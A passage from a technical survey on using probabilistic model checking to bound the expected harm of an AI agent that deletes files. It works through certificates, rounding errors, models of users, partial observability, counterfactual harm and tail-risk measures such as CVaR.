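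A certificate for an upper bound on total harm gives one number per state, and the checker applies the same substitution test as optimistic value iteration. In the original example, the certificate is 10 for each unfinished state and 0 for "done". The check takes only one pass through the actions. Loose bounds also pass, so an upper certificate does not show that the bound is tight. A lower certificate can show tightness, for instance by supplying a strategy that achieves the value, but a safety claim needs only the upper certificate.

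*Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues, 2025) gives certificates for upper and lower bounds on both best-case and worst-case expected totals in any finite MDP. Much of the paper treats a run that never reaches its target as having an infinite total. Under that convention, the certificate for a finite upper bound on the worst case must also give each state a whole-number rank. Every action in an unfinished state must have at least one possible next state with a smaller rank, which proves that the target stays within reach whatever the user does.

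The file-deletion model has no such ranks. Drafting needs a larger rank than at least one review state, but every review state needs a larger rank than drafting, because revising leads only to drafting. These requirements contradict each other, so no finite bound can be certified. This is correct, because the worst case is infinite under this convention.

The researchers added certificates to Storm and tried them on 447 problems. Exact policy iteration and a modified interval iteration together solved and certified 396. Producing a certificate took up to about twice the normal running time with policy iteration and typically 1.5 to 4 times with interval iteration. Models with up to 100,000 states usually took less than a minute, while those with more than ten million usually timed out. The certificates also exposed bugs in Storm's new code during development.

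The team built the checker with Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant, which is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. They used it to prove that a valid certificate implies the bound, and generated the checker from the definitions they had proved correct. The checker usually handles a model of a million states within 30 seconds, and spends much of that time reading the file.

### Rounding

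Most model checkers use floating-point numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits, and round each result to the nearest such number. A tiny rounding error can invalidate a certificate. Suppose rounding leaves 10 in the bad-plan state and 9.999999999999998 in the other two unfinished states. Substitution then gives slightly more than 9.999999999999998 for drafting, and an exact checker correctly rejects the certificate, because the true value is 10.

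Chatterjee and colleagues found that standard interval iteration produced many invalid certificates, probably for this reason. One repair is to round the lower sequence down and the upper sequence up. The bounds are then always valid, though they may converge more slowly or not at all. Another is to mix a little of the old value into each new one, so that the sequences keep moving in one direction by more than the rounding error. The best version of interval iteration in their tests used both repairs, mixing in 5% of the old value.

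Policy iteration and linear programming are exact in theory, but their floating-point versions can also return wrong answers. On the chain model, where value iteration stopped too soon, Storm's policy iteration was correct only for chains of up to 20 steps. The linear programming solver Gurobi was correct for up to 18 steps with its default tolerance and up to 28 with its tightest. On longer chains, both returned about 1/2.

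Hartmanns and colleagues also prove that policy iteration can turn a small error into a larger one. If it evaluates each strategy only approximately, it can fail to detect that another action is better. In their example, the method stops at a strategy with value 0.1 when the best has value 0.5, and they can construct such a model for any evaluation error above zero.

Exact arithmetic avoids rounding by storing every number as a fraction, but the fractions can become very long. Rational search runs ordinary value iteration and then looks for a nearby fraction that solves the equations exactly. It finished only 25 of the 80 benchmark problems, about half as many as exact policy iteration at its best. Exact policy iteration is therefore a reasonable first choice for a small model of an agent.

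### Programs with machine-checked proofs

The alternative to checking each answer with a certificate is to prove that the program is correct for every input. Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues (2025) did this in Isabelle/HOL in *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs*. Their proof extends from the mathematical definition of an MDP to low-level floating-point code that rounds in the safe direction. The verified code was built into mcsta and ran at speeds competitive with existing tools.

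The paper also shows why pen-and-paper proofs may not be enough. The published description of sound value iteration omitted a detail that matters on only one of the 78 models in a standard benchmark collection. mcsta's older code for interval iteration on expected totals failed to converge on some inputs.

The verified program computes only probabilities, so it does not cover expected harm in general. Probabilities are enough for the file-deleting agent, where harm happens at most once and is always 10 units. The highest probability of a bad deletion is 1, so the worst-case expected harm is 10 units. If each revision also caused some harm, or one session could include several bad deletions, an analyst would need a certificate for the expected total harm.

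### From the model to the agent

A valid certificate for the file-deleting agent proves that no strategy has an expected harm above 10, given a particular table of states, actions, probabilities and harm values. It does not prove that the table matches the agent, or even the PRISM file the analyst wrote. Chatterjee and colleagues did not verify the step that turns a PRISM file into the table, or the code that reads and writes the files passed to the checker.

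The proof also does not cover mistakes in the PRISM file. If the analyst forgets the line for "revise", the checker accepts a certificate for a bound of 1, although the real agent's worst case is still 10.

The computed bound can also be more precise than the inputs justify. With at most two revisions and an assumed 10% rate of bad plans, the bound is 2.71. If the true rate is 11%, the worst case is 2.95. That difference of 0.24 is tens of thousands of times larger than the numerical error a sound method allows at its usual setting, so beyond a few digits, it is more useful to measure how often the agent drafts a bad plan than to compute the bound more precisely.

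## How are user interventions modelled?

In the file-deletion example, the user can approve a plan, ask for a revision or cancel the job, and the model has so far left that decision completely open. An analyst could instead give each intervention a probability, use data to fix some decisions and leave the rest open, or treat the user as the agent's opponent in a game. The worst-case expected harm from nearly the same agent ranges from about 1 to 10, depending on which approach the analyst takes.

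### Giving each intervention a probability

Suppose that users approve with probability a, ask for a revision with probability r and otherwise cancel, whatever the quality of the plan. The expected harm x from the drafting state then satisfies

x = 0.1 × 10a + r x, so x = a / (1 − r).

With a = 0.8 and r = 0.15, this is 0.94. The model is now a Markov chain, so the best and worst cases are equal, and the result holds only for users with these habits.

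Averaging survey answers from users who behave differently can understate the expected harm. Suppose half of all users approve good plans and cancel bad ones, while the other half send back good plans and approve the first bad one. The expected harm is 0 for the first group and 10 for the second, so the average is 5. Averaging the users' survey answers would give a good plan a 0.5 chance of being sent back and a bad plan a 0.5 chance of approval, which yields an expected harm of only 0.91. Counting decisions in complete session logs gives the correct average of 5, because users in the second group review many more plans and their decisions therefore get more weight. This average is still only half the expected harm from a user in the second group.

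Realistic probabilities are also hard to find. Wang and Pinto (2023) explain in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* that engineers can model machines because they design them, whereas a model of a person has to account for psychological, neurological and social influences. Many of these are hidden states, such as boredom, trust and mental workload. Researchers have not agreed on a formal definition of workload, and their measures of it often give conflicting results.

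### Leaving the decision open

An analyst who knows only which interventions the interface offers can model the user's decision as a nondeterministic choice. Forejt and colleagues list an unknown environment, concurrency and underspecification as reasons for such choices, and all three can apply to users. Nobody knows what the next user will want, a user may press "cancel" while the agent is deleting files, and the way a revision request's wording affects the next draft is too complicated to model.

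The bound then requires no data about people and covers every way of using the listed interventions. The drawback is the higher figure of 10, which is calculated from the worst strategy, however unlikely.

### Filling in only what the data show

A learned model can combine the two approaches. Suppose that logs show users approving good plans 80% of the time, sending them back 15% of the time and cancelling otherwise, but contain too few bad plans to show what users do with those. The analyst can fix the first set of probabilities and leave the decision about bad plans open. The worst case then satisfies

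x = 0.9 × 0.15x + 0.1 max(10, x),

which gives 1.16. This covers any treatment of bad plans, but only by users who treat good plans as the logs describe.

In *Model Checking For Safe Navigation Among Humans*, Junges, Jansen and colleagues built a model of this kind for a person walking along a pavement, avoiding obstacles and picking up litter. They started from an existing model, based on experiments in a virtual environment, that scores each possible movement by the distance and direction of the nearest objects. They converted these scores into probabilities. When two obstacles were equally close, the model did not determine which one the walker would react to, so they left that choice open. An earlier version of the work, *Probabilistic Model Checking for Complex Cognitive Tasks* (2016), mentions scores based on too little data as another reason to leave choices open, but does not implement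 this. It also notes that exact ties in distance are rare in reality but common on a grid, so some of the open choices come from the grid rather than the walker's behaviour.

The researchers computed the lowest and highest probability that the walker reaches the far side. The gap between them measures how much the missing knowledge matters, and it was significant unless the walker moved very randomly. The part of the model based on data also had faults. Its walkers took wavy paths and often left the grid, partly because the scores did not penalise walking in circles or take the edges into account. Even when some choices are left open, the bounds can still be wrong if the remaining probabilities are wrong.

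In *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle (2025) learned a model of a driver following another car. An algorithm queried a simulated driver, built on a psychological theory of perception and decision-making, and condensed its responses into 13 states and 52 transitions. They then computed a strategy for an assistance system that warns the driver or brakes, so that the car never overtakes the one in front. The guarantee holds only if the human behaves as the learned model does. That model is deterministic and comes from a simulation, so it covers much less variation than a model that leaves the driver's choices open. They propose refining the model whenever tests against the full simulation reveal a failure, but they had not yet done this in the case study.

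### Whose choices are maximised?

So far the agent has had no decisions to make. Now suppose it can carry out an approved plan either by deleting the files permanently or by moving them to an archive. If the plan is bad, archiving the files does only 2 units of harm, because people can recover them with some trouble. The model now contains choices by both the agent and the user, but in an MDP a single strategy determines them all.

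Write α for a strategy of the agent, β for a strategy of the user, and E_{α,β}[H] for the expected harm when the two meet. The MDP gives

shared maximum = sup_α sup_β E_{α,β}[H]

shared minimum = inf_α inf_β E_{α,β}[H].

The maximum treats agent and user as working together to cause harm. The user waits for a bad plan, the agent deletes its files permanently, and the result is 10. The minimum lets both of them help, and the result is 0. For an agent that tries to limit harm against a hostile user, the relevant quantity is

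game value = inf_α sup_β E_{α,β}[H].

Here the agent archives everything, the user still waits for a bad plan, and the result is 2.

Computing this value requires a stochastic game, in which each state belongs to one of the players. Value iteration works much as before, but takes the minimum over actions in the agent's states and the maximum in the user's. The result bounds the real agent's expected harm only if the agent follows the minimising strategy. If the agent's behaviour is fixed and modelled with probabilities, only the user's choices remain open, so an MDP is enough. If the agent's choices are unknown, the shared maximum of 10 is still a valid bound.

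Using the shared minimum to design an agent is risky. When the user cancels every bad plan, deleting and archiving are equally harmless, so the strategy that attains the minimum may have the agent delete files permanently. A hostile user could then cause the full 10 units of harm.

| Model of the user | What the analyst must know | Users covered | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probabilities | How often users choose each intervention | Those with these habits | 0.94 |
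| Learned, with bad plans left open | How users treat good plans | Those who treat good plans this way | 1.16 |
| Nondeterministic choice | Which interventions exist | All | 10 |
| Player in a game | Which interventions exist, and the agent's options | All, if the agent archives | 2 |

Games can be much harder to solve. The pavement model for a walker on an 11×11 grid has 94,000 states, but adding a robot as the other player increases that to 74 million. Junges and colleagues report that finding a good strategy for the robot in that game took 70 hours.

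### A drone and its operator

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) models a drone's operator first with probabilities and then as a player in a game. The drone surveys a road network with six waypoints and several restricted zones, where flying is dangerous or an adversary is more likely to detect it. Software does most of the piloting. The operator steers the camera, has the drone circle again if an image is poor, and chooses the next road at three waypoints called checkpoints.

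In the first version, the operator's behaviour is entirely random. Workload is low or high with equal probability. In the baseline case, the operator gets a good image with probability 0.9 when workload is low and 0.8 when it is high. After ten images, fatigue multiplies both probabilities by 0.7. Road choices at the checkpoints also have fixed probabilities. Each extra circle takes 10 time units and each stretch of road takes 60.

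Only the drone's choices are left open, because the strategy that minimises mission time in an MDP would otherwise choose the operator's roads too, and the resulting plan would depend on an operator who always helps.

The combined model has about 60,000 states. For a mission to three of the waypoints, the fastest plan has an expected time of about 400 units and 0.75 expected entries into restricted zones. Avoiding the zones entirely takes at least 1,040 units, 2.6 times as long. The best plan also depends on the operator. It uses 8 units of fuel with an operator who always avoids the zones, and 5 units with one who takes the risky roads, though it then passes through a zone.

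Changing the road-choice probabilities affected the results far more than changing fatigue, because an extra stretch of road adds 60 time units, while fatigue adds only about 5 per waypoint. On average, a fresh operator gets a good image 85% of the time and needs 0.18 extra circles per waypoint, while a tired one succeeds 59.5% of the time and needs 0.68.

Feng and colleagues had no data on real operators, so they made up the numbers, following general trends in research on human performance. They assumed, for example, that accuracy is never worse under low workload than under high. Wang and Pinto cite evidence that too little work can also impair performance, which Feng's model cannot represent.

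In the second version, the operator is a separate player who can choose any road at a checkpoint and any angle of approach to a waypoint. With complete control, this player could send the drone round the same waypoints forever. The researchers considered that unrealistic, so they added a delegation probability, the chance that the operator lets the drone choose the road at a checkpoint. This requires fewer assumptions than a full set of road probabilities, and it does not depend on a particular map, so it could be estimated from past missions. When the operator delegates less often, the drone takes longer to finish, and avoiding restricted zones also takes longer.

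For an operator who never delegates, the paper gives an expected mission time of around 3,500 units. This is hard to reconcile with the map in PRISM's *Human-in-the-Loop UAV Mission Planning*, which publishes both the game and the MDP version of the model. Such an operator can keep the drone between waypoints 5 and 6 forever if it visits waypoint 6 first, or between 2 and 5 if it visits waypoint 2 first. The worst-case time should therefore be infinite. The published game also mistakenly gives a tired operator under high workload a good image every time, while the MDP version includes a chance of failure.

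Delegation would have a large effect on the file-deleting agent too. Suppose that, with probability d at each review, the user passes the decision to a colleague who approves good plans and cancels bad ones. The worst case becomes

x = (1 − d)(0.9x + 1),

which gives 4.74 for d = 0.1 and 0.91 for d = 0.5. Delegating one review in ten therefore cuts the bound by more than half, but a saboteur would never delegate, so the lower bound would not cover one. Feng and colleagues do not assume that their operator is hostile, which makes the assumption more reasonable for the drone.

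They also propose an admissible operating region, a compromise between fixed probabilities and a free choice. The analyst lists several sets of probabilities, each describing a known pattern of behaviour, and lets the worst-case user choose among them at every decision. Suppose careful users approve 90% of good plans and 10% of bad ones and send back the rest, while hasty users approve everything. The expected harm is 0.12 for a careful user and 1 for a hasty one. A user who is careful with good plans and hasty with bad ones has an expected harm of 1.10, the worst case over the whole region. The bound therefore covers people who switch between the two patterns, whom testing each type separately would miss.

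### Does the worst user know too much?

The bound of 10 depends on the user recognising every bad plan. Giro and D'Argenio illustrate this objection in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited* with a game in which one person tosses a coin and hides it, and another guesses the result. The guesser should be right half the time, but a standard model checker gives a maximum probability of 1 because it considers strategies in which the guesser sees the coin first.

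The worst user in the file-deletion example sends back good plans until a bad one arrives. Now suppose the user can't distinguish good plans from bad ones. The decision at the nth review can then depend only on n and perhaps on a coin toss, neither of which is related to the plan's quality. Let qₙ be the probability that the user approves the nth draft. That draft is bad with probability 0.1 whether or not the user approves it, so

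E[H] = Σ qₙ × 0.1 × 10 = Σ qₙ ≤ 1.

The sum is at most 1 because the user approves at most one plan. A user who approves the first draft reaches this maximum, so the worst case is exactly 1 for an uninformed user, compared with 10 for a user with full information. The difference comes entirely from revisions. If the user can only approve or cancel, the worst case is 1 with or without the information.

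An ordinary MDP can represent the uninformed user if the model samples the plan's quality only after approval. A single review state then replaces the two original ones, and approving there has an expected harm of 0.1 × 10 = 1. The value of this state is the smallest solution of v = max(1, v, 0), which is 1. This works because a draft's quality doesn't affect anything the user sees before deciding. In other models, merging states this way can change the answer.

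The figure of 1 is easy to misuse, however. Users who can't recognise a bad plan may still react to something that goes with it. Suppose that 80% of bad plans are long, compared with 10% of good ones. A user reads short plans and always finds something to change, but approves long plans without reading them. A long plan is bad with probability

0.1 × 0.8 / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.47,

so this user has an expected harm of 4.7. The user is lazy rather than hostile and has no idea which plans are bad, but still causes almost five times the harm that the limited-information bound allows. To use the lower bound, an analyst must show that users' decisions are unrelated to the quality of the plan, which is a stronger claim than that users can't judge it.

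An attacker may know even more. Someone who works with the files on the shared drive, or an outsider who has taken over that person's account, could recognise a bad plan from the file names. Against such users the figure of 10 is realistic. If the agent shows its full plan to people who know the files, the higher bound seems the better default. The lower bound is more plausible when no user can see what makes a plan bad, such as a hidden link between files.

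### Why limited information makes the problem harder

If a strategy can depend only on what the user observes, the model is a partially observable MDP (POMDP). *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs* (2022) defines the expected total reward for such strategies. A strategy of this kind must make the same choice after any two histories that look the same to the user, even if the underlying states differ.

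The best decision often depends on earlier observations as well as the current one. Suppose the user can run an automatic check any number of times, and each check independently raises a warning with probability 0.8 for a bad plan and 0.1 for a good one. A hostile user could approve a plan after one warning, or wait for several in a row and ask for a new draft whenever a check raises no warning. The expected harm is 4.71 if the user requires one warning, 8.77 for two and 9.83 for three. It approaches 10 as the required number grows, but no strategy reaches 10, because the user can never be certain that a plan is bad. The result that some worst-case strategy needs no memory, which holds for finite MDPs, therefore fails here.

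An exact calculation would have to track the user's belief, meaning the probability of each hidden state given everything observed so far. A belief can take infinitely many values even when the model has only a few states. Giro and D'Argenio prove that when each component sees only part of the system, no general algorithm can compute the maximum probability of reaching a given state, or even approximate it within a chosen error. They do this by translating a problem about probabilistic automata, machines that read a sequence of symbols and change state at random, into model checking. The problem is to find the sequence most likely to be accepted, and it was already known to have no general algorithm, even for approximate answers.

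*What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) notes that questions about whether a probability can exceed a threshold remain undecidable even if the user's strategy may use only finite memory, unless the analyst limits how much. Algorithms exist for some other questions, but they can be slow. According to *Equivalence of Games with Probabilistic Uncertainty and Partial-observation Games* (2012), deciding whether a strategy can reach a target with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, so every algorithm needs exponential time on some models. Deciding whether a strategy can reach the target with any positive probability takes only polynomial time.

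These results rule out a method that works for every model, but some models, such as the file-deletion example, are still easy. A fixed limit on the number of steps also makes the problem solvable in principle, because only finitely many histories are then possible, though their number can grow exponentially.

The ordinary MDP bound is valid in any case. As *Scaling Observation-aware Planning in Uncertain Domains* (2026) explains, a POMDP is an MDP with fewer allowed strategies, so a harm limit that holds for fully informed users also holds for users with less information. In *Distributed probabilistic input/output automata*, Giro and D'Argenio describe how to tighten such bounds by using standard model checking and ruling out strategies that rely on information a component doesn't have.

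In a game, giving the agent too much information has the opposite effect and makes the bound too low. Suppose the user can only approve or cancel, and archiving now adds 0.5 units of harm from storage whether the plan is good or bad. An agent that recognises bad plans would archive only those, for a worst-case expected harm of 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. But an agent that could recognise bad plans would not have proposed them. An agent that can't tell good plans from bad does best by archiving everything, for a worst-case expected harm of 0.25 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.7. Hajnorouzi and colleagues raise the same concern about driver assistance, where existing methods may compute a strategy that depends on mental states the car can't observe.

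### How much does the user control?

The gap between the best and worst cases shows how much the outcome depends on the open choices. If those choices are all the user's, it measures the user's control. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, use this idea to study whether an autonomous car hit a pedestrian on purpose. They define the scope of agency in a state s as

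scope(s) = P_max(s) − P_min(s),

where P_max and P_min are the highest and lowest probabilities of a collision over all the ways the car could drive. The scope of a whole trace is the average over its states. A second measure, the intention-quotient, locates the car's actual policy π between the extremes:

quotient(s) = (P_π(s) − P_min(s)) / (P_max(s) − P_min(s)).

A value near 1 means the car behaved almost as if it were trying to cause the collision. The researchers weight each state by its scope when combining the quotients along a trace, so states where the car had little influence count for less.

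In their test case, a parked truck hides the pedestrian and the road is slippery. The car's quotient is 0.73, but its scope is only 0.18, below the 0.5 they require for a conclusion. They therefore generate similar scenarios with different visibility, road conditions and pedestrian behaviour. Over 21 traces, the quotient rises to 0.84 and the scope to about 0.50, which is enough to count as evidence of intent. A second car ends with a quotient of 0.14, which is evidence against intent. The result for a third car is still inconclusive after 100 traces, with a quotient of 0.53.

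The measure can also help separate careless users from malicious ones. Suppose a user who approves everything receives a bad plan and approves it. If the interface only lets users approve or cancel, this user's quotient is 1, the same as a saboteur's, because approving is also the most harmful thing a saboteur could do. With unlimited revisions, the saboteur's quotient is still 1, but the careless user's falls to 0.55, because they would also have approved a good plan instead of waiting for a bad one.

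The result depends on which strategies the analyst compares. Cano Córdoba and colleagues exclude cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because comparing against such a car would be unfair. They also attribute every choice in the model to the car and treat the pedestrian as random. If an MDP contains choices by both an agent and its user, the gap measures their joint control. In the archiving example with free storage and unlimited revisions, that gap is 10, but if the agent always archives, the user's gap is 2.

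A gap can reflect missing data rather than control. In the pavement model, much of the gap reflects what the researchers did not know about the walker, and better data could reduce it without changing anyone's behaviour. The gap also depends on what the user knows. In the original file-deletion example, it is 10 for a user who recognises bad plans and 1 for a user whose decisions are unrelated to the plans' quality, even though both have the same three buttons.

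## How is harm turned into a number, and what does an expected value hide?

The file-deletion model assigns 10 units of harm to approving a bad plan and zero to everything else. A model checker accepts any non-negative numbers, and the bound it computes is only as meaningful as the numbers chosen. Choosing them requires answering several questions that the mathematics doesn't settle.

### What goes into a harm cost

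The model assigns no harm to cancelling, so an agent whose users always cancel has an expected harm of zero, even if the drive fills up and a team has to stop work. An analyst who counts failure to help as harm must assign harm to cancelling too.

Different kinds of harm need a common unit before they can be added together. Counting each wasted revision as 0.2 units of harm makes 50 of them as bad as one bad deletion. Anyone who thinks no amount of wasted time equals the loss of someone's thesis will reject this exchange rate and every other finite one. They need a separate measure and a separate bound for each kind of harm.

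Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, point out that simply summing harm across people treats one person's unit of harm as equal to another's and ignores who bears it. A policy that does 1 unit of harm to each of 1,000 people scores the same whether those people are picked at random or all belong to one poor minority. They suggest adding a penalty when the average harm in a listed group exceeds the overall average by a set margin. An analyst could also measure and bound each group's harm separately. The sum of the group bounds can overstate the worst-case total but never understate it. For example, if a user can delete either the design team's files or the sales team's, but not both, and each deletion does 10 units of harm, the worst case is 10 for each team and 10 in total, while the group bounds add up to 20.

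People's judgements don't settle how to add up small risks. The philosopher Alastair Norcross argues that most people consider one premature death worse than 5 million moderate headaches, and a one-in-a-million risk of death for each of 5 million people worse than one death. Yet the headaches seem worse than the same risk when it comes from driving to buy a headache remedy, so the three judgements form a circle. Beckers and colleagues suggest that this happens because people treat the familiar risk of driving as zero and exaggerate unfamiliar risks, such as poison gas. That may be right, but a harm bound that used such weights would leave out the five deaths expected from the driving.

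How much less a harm should count if it is later repaired is also an open question. In *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents*, Li, CH-Wang and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare plans for undoing damage that an agent had caused. They identified eight qualities that people value, including speed, likelihood of success and avoiding new harm. But pairs of annotators who judged the same plans agreed little more than chance would predict (Cohen's kappa was 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), so the study doesn't provide a consensus on which to base a discount for repair.

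Suppose the analyst decides that restoring deleted files from a backup leaves only 2 of the 10 units of harm, and that restoration succeeds with probability 0.6. Assigning −8 units to restoration would reduce the expected harm of a bad deletion to 10 − 0.6 × 8 = 5.2. However, value iteration that starts from 0 relies on harm never being negative. It is safer to count 2 units at the deletion and the other 8 when the backup expires unused, which gives 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 5.2 without negative values. If restoring the files is up to the user, the worst-case user never does it, and the expected harm returns to 10.

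Adding up harm along a run also assumes that a loss matters equally whatever came before it. Suppose a file has two copies in different folders. Deleting either copy alone does no harm, but deleting both does 10 units. No fixed harm value per deletion can express this. The state has to record whether the other copy still exists, so that the second deletion can be assigned 10 units. Recording more history in the state solves many such problems, but not all. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that a single reward function on states and actions cannot express most tasks that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what could have happened as well as what did.

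### Worse off than what?

On one common view, to harm people is to leave them worse off than they would otherwise have been. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, turn this into a formula by comparing an action with a default action, such as doing nothing. If U measures how good an outcome is for the person affected,

counterfactual harm = E[ max(0, U(default) − U(actual)) ]

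where both outcomes concern the same person in the same circumstances.

In one example, half of all untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, while treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. But treatment 1 harms no one, while 10% of all patients would have lived untreated but are killed by treatment 2. In general, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default. Here the gain is 0.3 for both treatments, calculated as 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2.

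Beckers and colleagues object that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Their own definition uses a default utility d, a level of wellbeing that serves as the standard, and compares the action with every available alternative. Suppose an action leads to outcome o, and an alternative would have led to o′. If choosing the action over the alternative caused o rather than o′, the harm is

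max(0, min(d, u(o′)) − u(o)),

and if there are several such alternatives, the largest value counts. With a cure as the default, treatment 1 now harms 16% of patients, those who die but would have survived treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms the 20% it kills.

Under this definition, the least harmful act may not have the highest expected utility. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable, with utility 0.5, while surgery has a 0.9 probability of curing them (utility 1) and a 0.1 probability of killing them (utility 0). Surgery has the higher expected utility, at 0.9 compared with 0.5. If the patient has long been used to medication, 0.5 is a reasonable default. Medication then does no harm, while surgery has a 0.1 probability of doing 0.5 units of harm. Minimising expected harm therefore favours medication, because surgery's expected harm is 0.05.

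If full health is the default instead, surgery does better on both measures, so whoever chooses the default can determine which treatment is recommended. Under the formula, medication does 0.5 units of harm to each of the 90% of patients whom surgery would have cured, for an average of 0.45 across all patients, while surgery still averages 0.05. The paper's simpler calculation would give 0.5 and 0.1, with the same ranking.

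Comparisons between pairs of options can also go round in a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways of managing tuberculosis, with outcomes ranked from 1 for death to 6 for a full cure:

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 with probability 1/6, otherwise 4 |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 or 5, equally likely |
| Weak antibiotics | 6 with probability 1/6, otherwise 3 |

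Strong antibiotics leave at most half of patients worse off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at most half worse off than strong ones. Yet weak antibiotics leave at least two-thirds of patients worse off than no treatment. The comparisons form a circle because they count how many patients are worse off and ignore by how much. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare expected utilities, which cannot produce a circle. If the ranks are used as utilities, all three options average 3.5, so by the identity from Richens and colleagues, expected benefit equals expected harm for every pair.

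### What a cost on states leaves out

Suppose that without the agent, a colleague would clear the drive by hand and delete needed files one time in twenty. The agent's user approves every plan, so the agent deletes needed files one time in ten. The expected harm is 1 with the agent and 0.5 without it.

The counterfactual harm depends on how often the agent destroys files that the colleague would have kept. If the agent and the colleague make mistakes independently, this happens with probability 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095, and the harm is 0.95. If the colleague only makes mistakes on drives where the agent does too, the harm is 0.5. If they never make mistakes on the same drive, it is 1. The MDP is the same in all three cases, and so is a cost that depends only on the current state and action, which is 10 for a bad deletion.

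To make this comparison, the state must record two courses of events: what the agent has done and what the colleague would have done with the same drive. The harm of 10 then counts only if the agent loses needed files and the colleague would not have. The model is still an ordinary MDP, but it is much larger, because pairing a million-state model with itself can give up to a trillion states. The analyst also needs to know how the two courses of events are related.

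*Causal Temporal Reasoning for Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemi and Paoletti, 2022) supplies that link with a structural causal model. In this model, each new state is a fixed function of the old state, the action and some random noise, so a run can be replayed with the same noise and different actions. But many such functions reproduce the same MDP while giving different counterfactuals, and we can't tell from records of ordinary runs which is right. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2025) therefore computes the range of counterfactual probabilities over all compatible causal models. These ranges go into an interval MDP, in which each transition probability is known only to lie in a range. For the colleague and the agent, the cautious answer is 1, the top of the range. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under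 Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for errors in the MDP's own probabilities.

Comparing averages is much easier than comparing paired runs. *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026) shows that a tool can often compare separately computed probabilities in polynomial time. Model checking on MDPs is undecidable for the more general logics that can also relate paired runs step by step.

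When an agent acts over many steps, the analyst must also decide when the comparison starts. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares actions from the current state at each step, so earlier losses become part of the baseline.

A bound of B on worst-case expected harm also limits expected counterfactual harm to B. If H is the harm with the agent and H* the harm without it, counterfactual harm is max(0, H − H*), which is never more than H because H* is not negative. The argument fails if the harm costs leave out something the default would have provided, such as the space a colleague would have freed on a job that the user cancels.

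### Three risks with the same expectation

Even when everyone accepts the number assigned to each harm, an expected value gives little information about how harm is spread over runs. The three risks below all have an expected harm of 1. The 99% quantile is the smallest level of harm that at least 99% of runs do not exceed, and the last column gives the average harm in the worst 1% of runs.

| Harm | Probability of 10 or more | 99% quantile | Average of worst 1% |
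|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for certain | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 with probability 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 with probability one in a million | 0.000001 | 0 | 100 |

A bound on expected harm does still limit large losses. Because harm is never negative, runs with harm of at least t contribute at least t × P(H ≥ t) to the expectation. Dividing by t gives Markov's inequality,

P(H ≥ t) ≤ E[H] / t ≤ B / t,

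which holds for every user if B is the worst-case expected harm. With B = 1, the probability of losing 1,000,000 units or more is at most one in a million. The third risk reaches this limit exactly, so no stronger conclusion follows from the expectation alone. An agent with this bound and 10 million sessions a year could still cause ten such losses a year on average.

Markov's inequality often gives a loose bound. In the ten-folder session without revisions, the worst-case expected harm is 10, so the inequality bounds the probability of 30 or more units of harm at 0.33. That much harm requires at least three bad deletions in ten, which has a true worst-case probability of 0.07.

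### Putting limits on the tail

To compute that 0.07, a model checker must include the harm so far in the state. It can stop counting at the threshold, so the session needs only four levels: 0, 10, 20, and 30 or more. If harm came in steps of 0.2, the same threshold would need 151 levels. Haase and Kiefer (2014), in *The Odds of Staying on Budget*, prove that this growth is unavoidable in general. Deciding whether some strategy keeps the total within a limit with a given probability is EXP-complete, so no algorithm can always do it in time polynomial in the number of digits in the harm values. The problem is still hard for models without loops, where it is PSPACE-complete. In practice, the method works well when the threshold is a small multiple of the unit of harm.

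A quantile query fixes the probability and returns the threshold. In the ten-folder session, harm stays within 20 at least 90% of the time, whatever the user does. *Computing Quantiles in Markov Reward Models* (Ummels and Baier, 2013) gives a polynomial-time method for probabilities of 0 or 1, but its method for other probabilities can take exponential time on an MDP.

A quantile doesn't depend on how bad the runs beyond it are. The 99% quantile of the million-unit risk is 0, and it would still be 0 if the loss were a billion. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), shown in the last column of the table, does include these losses, because it averages the harm over the worst runs, up to a chosen fraction of all runs. For the worst 10% of ten-folder sessions, CVaR is 28.5.

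CVaR is harder to compute because a state's CVaR can't be calculated from its successors' CVaRs alone. All the worst runs might pass through one successor, and then the others don't matter. According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), among coherent risk measures that depend solely on the distribution of outcomes, only the expectation and the worst possible outcome can be updated consistently from step to step.

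*Risk-aware Stochastic Shortest Path* (Meggendorfer, 2022) nevertheless gives exact algorithms for finding the strategy that minimises CVaR. The algorithms can take exponential time, and the best strategy may need exponential memory. On a robot-navigation model with 12,796 states, value iteration took 221 seconds for CVaR and 15 seconds for expected cost. On a communication protocol with 138,130 states, each took 3 seconds.

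A harm guarantee needs the highest CVaR over all users instead of the lowest. A standard formula helps here. For any level z and fraction α,

CVaR ≤ z + E[ max(0, H − z) ] / α.

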